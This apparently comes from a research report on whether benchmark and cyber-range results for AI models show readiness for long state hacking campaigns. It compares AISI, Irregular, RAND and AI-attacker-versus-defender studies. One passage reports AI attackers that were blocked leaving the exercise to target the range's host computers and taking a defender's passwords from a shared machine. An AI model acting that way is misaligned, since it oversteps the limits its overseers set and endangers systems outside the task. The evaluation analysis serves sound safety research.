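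*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI had not seen that behaviour in its earlier ranges. The institute had spent five months building and securing Zero Energy. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." If the people who design the hardest tests underestimate the next models, others probably should not be confident that models will continue to lack stealth or patience.

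Critics can accept the asymmetry and still argue that success on Zero Energy sets a minimum only for similar networks, because a campaign inside a monitored organisation is a different task. The same score can therefore understate what a model could do to the test network with better tools and overstate its readiness for a campaign. Much of the apparent conflict between the two readings disappears when people specify which task they mean.

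The conditions of a test can also raise a score. Zorz reports that a misconfigured router in Zero Energy gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and that AISI had to turn off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons. AISI also disabled OpenAI's safeguards against misuse, so the results do not measure what a member of the public could do with the same model. Better tools might more than offset these advantages, but nobody has measured whether they do.

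Evasion is an exception to the pattern of models later gaining skills they had lacked. On Irregular's tests of whether a model can avoid detection, GPT-6 Astra averaged 52% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although Astra reached 100% on Irregular's tasks in attacking simulated networks and exploiting flaws. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges in FrontierCyber, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

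Google DeepMind's tests produced the opposite order in 2025. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest (40%) on operational security, which includes avoiding discovery, and lowest (6.25%) on exploiting flaws. The two sets of tasks differ, so the percentages are not comparable, but the change in order suggests that exploitation has improved much faster than stealth. Long campaigns depend more on stealth than on exploitation. Still, results from two models from one company are not enough to show that progress on stealth has stopped.

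If every failure counts as a sign that the evaluator did not try hard enough, no result can count against the claim that a model has a hidden ability. To avoid this, an evaluator has to decide beforehand what budget, scaffold and amount of expert help would make a failure evidence that the model lacks the ability.

### Speed, scale and cost

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, that helps organisations protect themselves. Its *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change the goals of hostile actors fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. On the scale that British government analysts use, "highly likely" means a probability of roughly 80 to 90%.

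In its earlier assessment, which looked ahead to 2027, NCSC said that AI would almost certainly continue to make "elements" of intrusion operations more effective and efficient. On this view, AI can add to the threat by improving individual elements, without ever running an operation from start to finish.

NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* extends the outlook to 2028. The agency's most specific public judgment for that period is about legacy technology. NCSC expects that attackers will likely use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in it at scale, according to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* from RUSI, a London defence think tank. Attackers would need to find and enter many neglected systems before their owners repaired them, but they would not need patience or a secret flaw.

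NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, thinks there are plenty of those. Constantin (2026) quotes him in *NCSC annual review* as saying, "For decades we have collectively got away with tech on the cheap." State operators also already attack in volume. Horne counted 200 attacks linked to hostile states on Britain's critical infrastructure in the first five months of the year, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*. Few of these can have resembled Volt Typhoon's five-year stay, so a standard based on the most patient campaigns would leave out most of what states do.

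Rodriguez and colleagues turned a similar idea into a method for choosing tests. Their "cost collapse" argument is that advanced attacks have mostly been limited to well-funded groups because some stages are expensive. Finding a previously unknown flaw, for example, can take an expert months. If AI does part of that work, the whole attack costs less and more people can afford it. They consider this fall in cost the main risk from advanced AI in this field.

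Their framework has four steps. In the first, the researchers assembled a set of typical attacks, borrowing from the way statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of typical goods. They examined more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of past intrusions, and settled on seven types of attack, including phishing, malicious software and the use of previously unknown flaws.

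Next they looked for bottlenecks, the stages where time, effort or lack of expertise holds attackers back. They used Mandiant's records of real intrusions and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage in past cases. The third step is to test AI systems on those stages, recording how long the system takes, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user needs and how easily it can repeat the work on other targets. The last step combines these measurements into a score for how much cheaper the attacks have become.

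Suppose an operation takes a team 100 working days, with 60 spent finding a way in, 30 exploring the network and 10 sorting the copied documents. An AI system that cuts the sorting time by 90% saves 9 days. One that cuts the time spent finding a way in by 90% saves 54 days, so the team can run about two operations in the time one used to take. The two systems may score the same on tests of their own specialities, and neither could run the operation alone.

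A modest success rate can also be valuable if the attacker loses little by failing. A system that gets into 2% of the organisations it tries is a poor choice for entering one particular ministry, but it would give an attacker footholds in 20 organisations out of 1,000. People could then choose the few worth pursuing. On this view, human staff can supply the patience and judgment that the tests don't measure.

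Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish *capability uplift*, which lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, from *throughput uplift*, which lets attackers carry out more of them, faster. In 2025 they concluded that AI mainly gave attackers speed and scale rather than breakthrough capabilities. They based that conclusion on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which current models far surpass. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile systems. A government with its own specialists might value such a model mainly for saving their time, but a small group without specialists would gain an ability it never had.

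NCSC's language has become stronger too. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published in December 2026, it told all organisations that progress in advanced models changes their calculation of risk. This does not contradict the agency's earlier assessments, because a large enough gain in efficiency can amount to a change in what attackers can do. But it makes "only faster and cheaper" a poor summary of those assessments.

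The main objection is that the need for secrecy limits long campaigns more than labour does. The SolarWinds operators passed over most of the organisations they could have entered, apparently to stay hidden, and cheaper labour would not have made entering them any safer. Maschmeyer's argument about speed and control supports the same expectation. If the objection is right, AI could transform crime and opportunistic attacks but have little effect on the most patient espionage.

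Secrecy takes more labour than the objection implies. Volt Typhoon's covert network, for example, needed daily work. If AI reduced this work, a team could use the time saved to stay hidden for longer or in more places. Tests of ability, specifically of stealth, would still be needed to show whether the team could do so without making mistakes that reveal it.

Google DeepMind's framework has the same dependence. Its four steps end in a measure of cost, but Rodriguez and colleagues mainly report success rates on 50 CTFs, from which they infer where costs might fall. They also acknowledge that estimates of a stage's cost are subjective and depend on context. The basket covers seven common types of attack, but none is specifically a long, hidden stay in someone's network, which limits its use for assessing state campaigns. The cost of defence may also fall, as Sperisen and colleagues point out,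 and an attacker gains only if the cost of attack falls faster.

### Five questions that divide the views

The three views lead to different expectations on five questions. The table gives the simplest version of each view, which some people who lean towards it would qualify.

| Question | If scores overstate readiness | If scores are a floor | If cost matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do single skills combine into an operation? | Not reliably, because planning and recovery are separate skills | Yes, after a delay | People can join the pieces |
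| What do defenders change? | Mistakes that are free in a test can end an operation | Less over time, as models get better at avoiding notice | Attackers lose more footholds but can afford to |
| Does judgment lag behind technical skill? | Yes, and tests barely measure it | Perhaps, but not for long | Staff can supply it |
| Can task length stand for the difficulty of a campaign? | No, because waiting and hiding are not just long tasks | Roughly, since longer tasks need more planning | The hours of work saved matter more |
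| What should real cases look like? | AI does single jobs and people run the campaign | AI does work that evaluators had recently thought beyond it | More attacks, mostly by familiar methods |

Irregular's results illustrate the dispute about combining skills. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on single network-attack tasks and 85% on single exploitation tasks, but only 27% on the multi-stage scenarios. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on both kinds of single task and 59% on the scenarios. The scenario average more than doubled while the single-task averages rose moderately, which is roughly what happens when small failure rates compound over a chain of steps.

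But compounding cannot be the only difficulty, because a model that never failed the single tasks would then never fail a full scenario. Either the steps in the scenarios are harder than the single tasks, or connecting them takes a skill that the single tasks do not test. If the steps are harder, better technical skill should close the gap. If connecting them is a separate skill, evaluators have to measure it directly.

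Which statistic matters depends on whether defenders let an attacker retry. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios, which is the relevant figure for an attacker who can fail unnoticed and try again. For an attacker with only one chance, the relevant figure is the average of 59%. Defenders who notice a failed attempt can leave the attacker with only that one chance. How often they do so depends on their skill, and Sperisen and colleagues warn that the results of tests with active defenders will depend on it too. A model could beat an inattentive team and lose to a good one, so a single result against "active defenders" would be hard to interpret without a description of the team.

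Judgment is harder to isolate. The models that solved Zero Energy had to use a form of judgment to decide which ideas to test and when to abandon them. They never had to decide whether a promising step was worth the risk of exposure, because exposure had no consequences. Persistence and judgment can also look alike in such a test, since a model that tries fifty approaches and a model that picks the right one at the start both solve the range. Only the second would be much use to an operator who has to avoid attention. To tell the two apart, evaluators would need to examine the discarded attempts or penalize them.

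The question about task length concerns an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured in the hours a human expert would need. Five years of access to a network can be treated as a single task, far longer than any horizon researchers have measured, or as many short tasks with waits in between. Volt Typhoon's working sessions were far shorter than the time AISI estimates an expert would need for The Last Ones. On the second view, today's models may already be able to handle one session's work, and the difficulty is carrying over what the next session needs, such as knowledge of the network, a sense of what the staff have noticed, and a reason to continue.

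Real intrusions could in principle answer more questions than any test, because they involve real defenders and real consequences. But investigators have to know whether a person or a model made the decisions, and traces on a victim's network may show only which commands the intruder ran. An AI company can examine how people used its own service, but it can't see a model that attackers run on their own computers. If no one had found a campaign run entirely by AI, the reason would also be unclear. States may lack systems that can run one, they may have capable staff and see no reason to give up control, or they may have done so undetected.

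## From single tasks to whole networks

The easiest of these questions to check is whether models can combine single skills into an operation, because evaluators have tested the same models on both isolated and chained tasks. During 2026 the best models solved so many of the isolated tasks that the chained tests became the main way to tell them apart.

### When single tasks stop separating models

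A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates them. RAND's work shows how quickly CTFs approached saturation, because its researchers gave the same challenges first to people and later to AI agents. In the first study, participants had eight hours and could use the best chatbots of August 2025. Sperisen and colleagues report that almost nobody solved the harder challenges, even among technical users with some security background, and that the chatbots' help made no statistically significant difference.

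The researchers then tested Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models on the challenges using the company's Claude Code program, which lets a model run commands on a computer. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20 in model usage. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people stepped in only when a process froze.

The later study used newer models, which could act directly instead of advising a person. Someone who works through a chatbot has to understand its suggestions, carry them out correctly and describe the results, and any of these steps could have held back the 2025 participants. RAND's comparison therefore doesn't separate the improvement due to better models from the improvement due to letting them act directly. The distinction matters little to anyone worried about unskilled attackers, since the newer tool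 is on public sale.

Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that a different model had left behind on the same target, which saved time and money. An evaluator who doesn't fully reset a target may therefore overestimate the next model's ability. The researchers add that an organisation that only partly repairs a system after an intrusion may make the next intrusion quicker and cheaper.

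AISI's tests followed a similar course. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of its expert-level CTFs. A year later, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time. The six longest tasks in AISI's collection of single-skill tests would each take an expert an estimated eight hours or more. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved all six every time, within a limit of only 2.5 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth too once AISI removed the limit.

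Models can also be hard to tell apart before they reach perfect scores. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* notes that Mythos Preview completed more than 85% of AISI's "apprentice" tasks, but GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3 had broadly comparable scores. The differences became clear only when the models were tested on a whole network.

A perfect score is even weaker evidence of how far a skill extends. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. MindFort, a security company, describes this benchmark as 20 serious flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, taken from 13 released versions. The benchmark no longer distinguished between models, so OpenAI also used a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model scored 39.0% on that version, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a review of OpenAI's figures by the consultancy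 noze. It scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a harder test of the same kind of skill.

One possible reason for the drop from 100% to 39% is that the model saw public discussion of the older flaws in training, which would mean that the original score partly measured memory. Another is that the recent flaws are harder to exploit, which would mean that the skill is real but limited. In either case, evaluators can still make single tasks that the best models fail if they keep replacing the flaws. But those tasks would not show whether a model can use one success to reach the next.

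### The arithmetic of a chain

In the earlier example of 32 independent steps with one try at each, a 95% chance of success per step gave about a 19% chance of finishing the chain. At 90% per step, that falls to about 3% (0.9 to the power of 32), and the model completes about nine steps on average before its first failure. Someone who saw only the 90% figure would probably expect a much more successful attacker.

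Suppose the model can retry a failed step once. If the second try is as likely to succeed as the first, the chance of failing both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. The model then completes each step 99% of the time and the whole chain about 72% of the time. With a third try at each step, it completes the chain about 97% of the time, though each try still has a 90% chance of success.

Alternative routes help in a similar way. For example, the 32 steps might form four stretches of eight, with two separate routes through each stretch. With one try per step, a given route works about 43% of the time, but at least one of the two works about 68% of the time. The chance of getting through all four stretches rises from 3% to about 21%.

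Both calculations assume that failures are random. A model that fails at random can eventually finish the chain by retrying failed steps. Another model might also average 90%, but because it can always do nine kinds of step in ten and can never do the tenth. However often it tries, it will fail at the first step of that tenth kind, so it can't finish the chain unless another route avoids that step. A set of single tasks gives both models the same score.

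The calculations also assume that a failed try has no consequence except the tokens it uses. That is true in most ranges, but defenders who respond to a failure can prevent another try.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones was AISI's first attempt to measure chaining on a whole network. The range has a 32-step route that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

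Mythos Preview completed roughly 220 steps in total, 96 of them in the three complete attempts. The other seven attempts therefore reached about step 18 on average. They count as failures, but an intruder who got that far into an organisation's network would be more than halfway to the goal.

Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached its limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to get further with more. This is consistent with many of the failures being accidents, because more tokens give a model more chances to retry and more time to look for another route. They wouldn't help a model that had reached a step it could never do.

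AISI reports that the later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, luck alone could produce that difference. But the later version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts, and luck is a less likely explanation for both results together.

Cooling Tower represents an attack on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. The earlier version of Mythos Preview failed there, but AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. It had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the attempt did not properly test its skill at the industrial part. A chained test can hide a skill as well as expose a weakness, because a model that fails early cannot show what it could have done later. To measure skill at a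 particular late stage, evaluators need to test that stage separately or start some attempts from it.

Success rates multiply across a chain of steps, which helps to explain why The Last Ones separated models that scored alike on single tasks. If every step were equally hard and allowed one try, a model that completed 30% of its attempts would need a success rate of about 96% per step, and one that completed 60% would need about 98%. An evaluator might need hundreds of single tasks to detect that difference, but on the range it doubles the share of attempts completed.

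Neither range had defenders. AISI said in April that such ranges would soon be so easy that they could no longer distinguish between the most capable models or show a trend, and it began building harder ones.

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that NCSC reviewed the design. The builders used threat modelling, which means working out who might attack a system and how, and protecting it accordingly. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether a model can find and exploit an attack path in such a network by itself.

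In The Last Ones, the designers made sure that each completed step led to another. Zero Energy had no planted route, so the model had to put the chain together itself, with no guarantee that what it gained from one step would be useful for the next. Success in Zero Energy is therefore better evidence of planning than success in The Last Ones.

AISI tested three OpenAI models. The figures below combine Constantin's account with Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

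| Model | Runs solved | Median time to solve | Median cost to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A fault in AISI's infrastructure, unrelated to the model, cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Most headlines gave the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, about a third of its median time, and cost about $50. Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9 objects that this compares passing a test with making it, and that the useful comparison would be with human attackers.

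A model with a true success rate of 78% would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times out of twelve, so the model may sometimes fail. But the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only in July, is far too large to be explained by chance. Sol's score of zero applies to one set-up, and AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

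Zero Energy was therefore saturated as a pass-or-fail test the first time AISI used it. Only speed and cost still separate the two Astra models. These measures are useful, but they don't show how a slightly harder network would affect the success rate. According to Thesis9, AISI also said it could not precisely quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. The evidence that it is much harder comes from its design and from Sol's failure.

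The costs include only use of the model, not getting a foothold in a real organisation, the infrastructure behind an attack or the people who would use the results. But another few hundred dollars per attempt would make almost no difference to a government that already pays for those.

### The limits of the Zero Energy result

The misconfigured router put the models in roughly the position of an attacker with a foothold, although they had no login credentials. The runs are therefore good evidence that the models could move through the network, but weak evidence that they could have entered it from outside. Thesis9 reports that the next version of the range will have two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold, so that AISI can measure the two abilities separately.

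Because no security team was watching, a model could set off alerts throughout a run and still succeed. The test did not measure whether the model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a live network.

The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems. This probably left the models fewer ways in, as did the absence of real users, but a larger network would have taken longer to understand and contained more dead ends. The models had no internet access, so they could not look things up or fetch tools during a run, as a real attacker normally could.

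The public version of the model also has the safeguards that AISI disabled. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told the Guardian that it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter protections and extra checks on people who want broader access. The result with safeguards off is more relevant to a state that has its own comparable model or can get around the protections, but it overstates what a state operator could do with an ordinary account.

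OpenAI gives a model its highest cybersecurity rating, "Critical", if the model meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new attack on hardened targets from start to finish when given only a general goal. AISI thinks Zero Energy supports the rating, particularly on the second condition.

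That conclusion depends on what counts as hardened. Irregular, which tested GPT-6 Astra separately, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two findings are compatible if Zero Energy was a well-built company network and Irregular's hardest targets were even better protected. The defences of a government ministry or a defence contractor could fall anywhere between those two levels, and calling them "hardened" does not specify where.

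The NCSC responded on 1 December 2026, the day AISI published its results. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC called the results "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security patches within hours.

Zero Energy is only indirect evidence for that advice, because the models began inside the network. Tests on real products are better evidence, because organisations expose those products to the internet. Fast patching helps mainly against flaws that already have a fix, including the publicly known ones that Salt Typhoon used successfully. It would do less against an intruder who is already inside the network.

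### Irregular's scenarios and real products

Irregular's results help show how far the Zero Energy finding depends on one network. *CyScenarioBench* explains how the company builds its multi-stage scenarios. Staff study a real incident and work out what the attackers decided and what limited their choices. They turn this into an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and what an attacker must have before each step. Then they build a new simulated organisation to match and keep it private, so no model can have seen the solution.

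The company distinguishes three levels. A task exercises one skill, a path follows one branch of the tree, and a campaign is a complete simulated attack with several possible routes and much uncertainty. These campaigns are far shorter than the intrusion campaigns that states run. Some scenarios include monitoring tools that react to the attacker and simulated employees who vary in how cautious they are with strangers.

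According to Irregular, models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order, follow a branching plan or recover from their own mistakes. For example, a model may lose track of earlier facts as the record grows, or act on an outdated picture of the network. These failures occur between steps, so a test of any single step would miss them.

Irregular's argument implies that single-task tests overestimate the risk from models, although Irregular concludes that they underestimate it. A test that hides a model's failures overestimates what the model could do in an operation. Single-task tests could still underestimate the risk, because they do not measure how much a model helps an unskilled person through a whole attack. Irregular designed the benchmark mainly with such attackers in mind, whereas a state team would have people who could keep track of the plan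 themselves.

According to Irregular, GPT-6 Astra more than doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's average on these scenarios and solved one that no OpenAI model had solved before. Irregular acknowledges that its tools for measuring how errors build up over a long run are still coarse, so GPT-6 Astra's remaining failures are hard to interpret.

On FrontierCyber, Irregular's test on real products, Sol solved 34 challenges and Astra solved 86. Irregular had sorted the challenges by expected difficulty beforehand.

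| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The experts' predictions of difficulty were not very accurate below the top level, Elite. Sol did about equally well on the first three levels, and Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Experts evidently can't always predict which tasks will be difficult for a model, which is a reason for caution about any forecast based on how hard a task looks to people. Neither model solved any of the Elite challenges, and most of the medium and hard ones also went unsolved.

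One of the challenges Astra solved covered a valuable part of an attack, but not the whole attack. The model found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in the part of a common browser that runs websites' code. But the test configuration had switched off the browser's sandbox, which isolates this code from the rest of the computer. Irregular notes that an attacker would need another flaw to get past the sandbox on an ordinary machine.

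### How much carries over

Put together, the results for Sol and Astra allow a direct comparison between single tasks and chained ones.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single network-attack tasks | 94% | 100% |
| Single exploitation tasks | 85% | 100% |
| CyScenarioBench, average | 27% | 59% |
| Zero Energy | No runs solved | 11 of 11 completed runs |

The model that did better on single tasks also did better on chained ones, so the skills are clearly related. But the size of the difference would have been very hard to predict from the first two rows, where Sol looks only slightly weaker than Astra. Sol failed every run on a network where Astra never failed. Two models from one company are a small sample, but Mythos Preview and its rivals showed the same pattern in April, with similar scores on many single tasks and clear differences on The Last Ones.

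High scores on single tasks therefore appear to be necessary for chaining, at least for a model working alone, but they do not show how well a model will chain. Evaluators therefore have to test whole networks directly. A government that relied on CTF scores could have missed almost all of the change between July and December 2026.

These results show that models can connect the steps of an attack. In late 2025 it was still reasonable to argue that they could only do the steps separately. Models have since connected dozens of steps on a prepared route and found their own way through a protected company network without human help. The need to chain stages is no longer a good reason to think that an AI system could not carry out the technical part of an intrusion into an unmonitored network.

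The range results leave the start and end of the attack chain less certain. AISI gave its models access in two ranges and accidentally gave them some in the third, so the results provide little evidence about entry from outside. The designers also chose the goal in each range, so the models did not have to decide what to steal, and they did not have to stay in the network after reaching the goal. Even GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted less than two days, whereas the SolarWinds operators spent about two months on their rehearsal alone.

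On chained tests, Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run but failed about four in ten of its attempts at Irregular's scenarios. The gap could come from different budgets or different kinds of task. It could also arise because some of Irregular's scenarios contain simulated people and monitoring tools that react to the attacker, while Zero Energy had nobody to respond. If those reactions are part of the reason, a model that always succeeds on an unmonitored network could fail much more often once somebody monitors it.

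## What changes when defenders respond

In most of the tests described so far, an AI system that makes a mistake loses only time and tokens. When a defender is responding, a mistake has larger and more lasting consequences. A defender who notices a failed login can change the password, disconnect the machine the login came from and look for anything else the intruder has touched, so a route that worked an hour earlier may no longer exist. An operation that has to stay hidden can fail once it is detected, even if every technical step has worked.

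The 32-step chain from earlier shows how much the defenders' response matters. Suppose each try at a step has a 90% chance of success and the attacker can try as often as it likes. If nobody notices the failed tries, it always finishes eventually. Now suppose that staff notice a share *d* of the failed tries and remove the attacker when they do. The chance of getting through one step is then 0.9 / (1 − 0.1 × (1 − *d*)), and the chance of finishing is that number raised to the 32nd power. With the same skill, the attacker's chance of finishing is about 70% if staff notice one failure in ten, 18% if they notice half, and 3% if they notice every failure. Real odds would be worse for the attacker, because staff can notice a successful step too.

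### Controls, logs and people who act

Testers use the word "defended" for networks with very different protection. Suppose someone tries to guess the password to a company's file server at three in the morning. An automated control might lock the account after five wrong guesses, whoever is guessing. A log only records the attempts, so if nobody reads it for a week, the intruder has a week to work. A response requires a person or an AI system to read the log that night, decide that the guesser is probably not a forgetful employee, and act.

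An automated control is still part of the puzzle the attacker has to solve, because it behaves the same way each time and the attacker can learn its rules. A log doesn't hinder the attacker until somebody reads it. Human defenders respond to what the attacker has just done, and they can also learn during the attack. The SolarWinds campaign ended because FireEye staff followed up an odd phone registration that a log alone would only have recorded.

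AISI's ranges have so far only partly simulated an active defense. In April 2026, the institute said it aimed to simulate networks with endpoint detection (software that watches individual computers) and real-time incident response, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but, Zorz reports, nobody to respond. Irregular scores whether a model avoids detection but has reported no results against a live team. Most published tests with responding defenders come from a smaller group of researchers, who used AI systems as both attackers and defenders.

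### Contests between AI attackers and defenders

In attack-and-defence CTF, players protect their own machines while attacking their opponents'. A 2025 study led by Francesco Balassone set AI attackers and defenders against each other in such contests. According to a summary by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the study found no statistically significant difference in performance between the two sides.

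That result doesn't show that attack and defence are evenly matched, because a small study can miss a real difference. If attackers won 12 contests out of 20 and defenders won 8 out of another 20, for example, the gap would not be statistically significant, but it would matter to anyone defending a network. The contests also involved much less infrastructure than a company's network. Nobody can repeat the study under the same conditions, because Hack The Box has closed the platform that hosted the contests.

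### The same networks with and without a defender

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, from April 2026, is a more direct test. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran an AI attacker on several networks, first alone and then with an AI defender present. The attacker was always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers.

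The defenders knew much more than the attacker. On the two most complex networks, the attacker received little more than a starting address, while the defender had a plan of the network, the administrators' passwords and access to the monitoring systems. The defender also started 30 minutes earlier. The researchers consider the difference in knowledge realistic, since an organisation knows its own network and an intruder has to discover it.

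The two simpler networks, of 6 and 30 machines, came from an open-source collection called MHBench, and each attempt lasted an hour. A company that sells cyber exercises to military and government clients supplied the two more complex networks, of about 20 and about 15 machines. One modelled a technology company's network, and the other modelled a healthcare provider and a government agency in a military intelligence exercise. The table shows the results when the defenders covered the whole network.

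| Network | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | No flags | No flags |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | No flags | No flags |
| Enterprise | 11 machines in 4.2 hours | 6 machines in 12.2 hours | 11 machines in 4.8 hours |
| Military | 16 machines in about 48 hours | None in 6.9 hours | None in 4.7 hours |

In the paper's headline result, defenders reduced attacker success to between 0 and 55%. The upper figure matches the enterprise result with Opus 4.6 defending, where the attacker compromised 6 machines instead of 11 (55%) and took three times as long. But the attacker still gained control of the network. The defender had changed passwords across the network but left its own monitoring system unsecured, which gave the attacker a way back in.

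The headline result leaves out the less successful defences. When a defender protected only one machine on an MHBench network, the attacker still captured 60–70% of the flags, because it could usually go round that machine. On the enterprise network, alias2-mini detected the attacker in about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus 4.6. This made no difference to the number of machines lost, because alias2-mini spent most of its effort on measures that did not affect the attack. After four hours, it accidentally locked itself out.

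The most striking result, the fall from 16 compromised machines to none on the military network, compares runs of very different lengths. Without a defender, the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions, while the defended runs lasted five and seven hours. It is fairer to compare the defended runs with the attacker's first undefended session, which lasted just over four hours and ended with 3 machines compromised. On that comparison, the fall is only from 3 machines to none.

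It's also unclear how much of that fall the defenders caused. Opus 4.6 detected the attacker after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later. alias2-mini watched the wrong part of the network, put its protective rules on its own machine and never detected the attack, but the attacker compromised nothing in that run either. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute this to existing protections, including strong passwords. A score of zero for the attacker can therefore mean that the defender did well, that the network was hard to enter, or that the attacker was unlucky during the few hours of the run.

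Each defender model ran only once on the enterprise network and once on the military network, so luck could account for some of the other differences too. One of the two undefended runs on the enterprise network also ended with 6 compromised machines, after several workstations crashed. According to the paper, outcomes vary from run to run, and judging them requires statistics rather than single runs.

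### Preparation and response

Much of the benefit in these experiments came from preparation. On the two MHBench networks, the defenders finished their first round of protective changes within 15 minutes. An unopposed attacker took 22 minutes to capture its first flag on the larger network and 29 on the other, so the defenders had closed most of the routes before they would have needed to respond. This is useful evidence that AI can secure a neglected network quickly, but weaker evidence about a contest between an intruder and a team that reacts to it.

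Real security teams don't get 30 minutes' warning of an attack. Volt Typhoon's victims would have had to identify the right half hour in a period of about five years. A defender is most alert when it starts work just before an attack and has nothing else to do. Human staff have other duties and many false alarms to deal with, and an organisation that pays for an AI defender would have to keep it useful through long periods when nothing happens.

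The enterprise and military networks came closer to posing the problem of long dwell time, because the exercise company had planted traces of an earlier intrusion, including malicious software that was still in place. Even with full access to the network, the defenders found and removed such software in only two of the four runs. Opus 4.6 did so on the military network but not on the enterprise one, and alias2-mini did the reverse. These were incidental results from a few hours of work, and an experienced operator would presumably be harder to find than the traces planted for an exercise.

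The attacker set off thousands of alerts even though the researchers had instructed it to work quietly, and they conclude that their results probably overestimate how well the defenders would detect a realistic opponent. Opus 4.6 is also no longer among the strongest attackers. It never finished The Last Ones, whereas GPT-6 Astra has solved the much harder Zero Energy. Newer models would improve the defence as well, so it is hard to predict whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

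Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that a static range becomes too easy as models improve, but a range with AI defenders should stay difficult because the same progress strengthens both sides. However, the score then depends on the defender as well as the attacker. An attacker whose success rate stays at 40% for a year may still have become far more dangerous to organisations whose defences have not kept up. Evaluators could detect this by also testing each new attacker against an unchanged defender, although that test would also become too easy eventually.

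When defenders blocked them, some attackers went outside the exercise and targeted the computers that hosted the range, until the researchers prohibited this. In one run, the attacker found the defender's instructions, including passwords, on a machine they shared, and the researchers then separated the attacker from the defender. These incidents could have spoiled the measurements, but they also resemble real intrusions, where nothing is off limits to attackers and a defender's own systems are worth attacking.

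### Twenty more runs

In June 2026, many of the same researchers published a larger experiment, *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026). They ran 20 attacks on an enterprise range and a military range from the same exercise company. They gave the attacker five profiles, each based on public descriptions of a known state group, and tested each profile on both ranges against both defender models. Each run lasted about six hours, including the defender's 30-minute start.

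All ten attacks on the enterprise range succeeded, each compromising between 2 and 12 machines. All ten on the military range ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. Neither the attacker's profile nor the choice of defender changed whether an attack succeeded.

Such a clean split is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it mostly reflects a difference between the two networks. The military range had already proved much harder for the attacker in April, when nobody was defending it. Because every run in June included a defender, the experiment cannot show how much the defenders contributed. It does show that an AI defender was not enough to protect the enterprise network. In eight of the ten enterprise runs, the attacker even took over the defender's management software.

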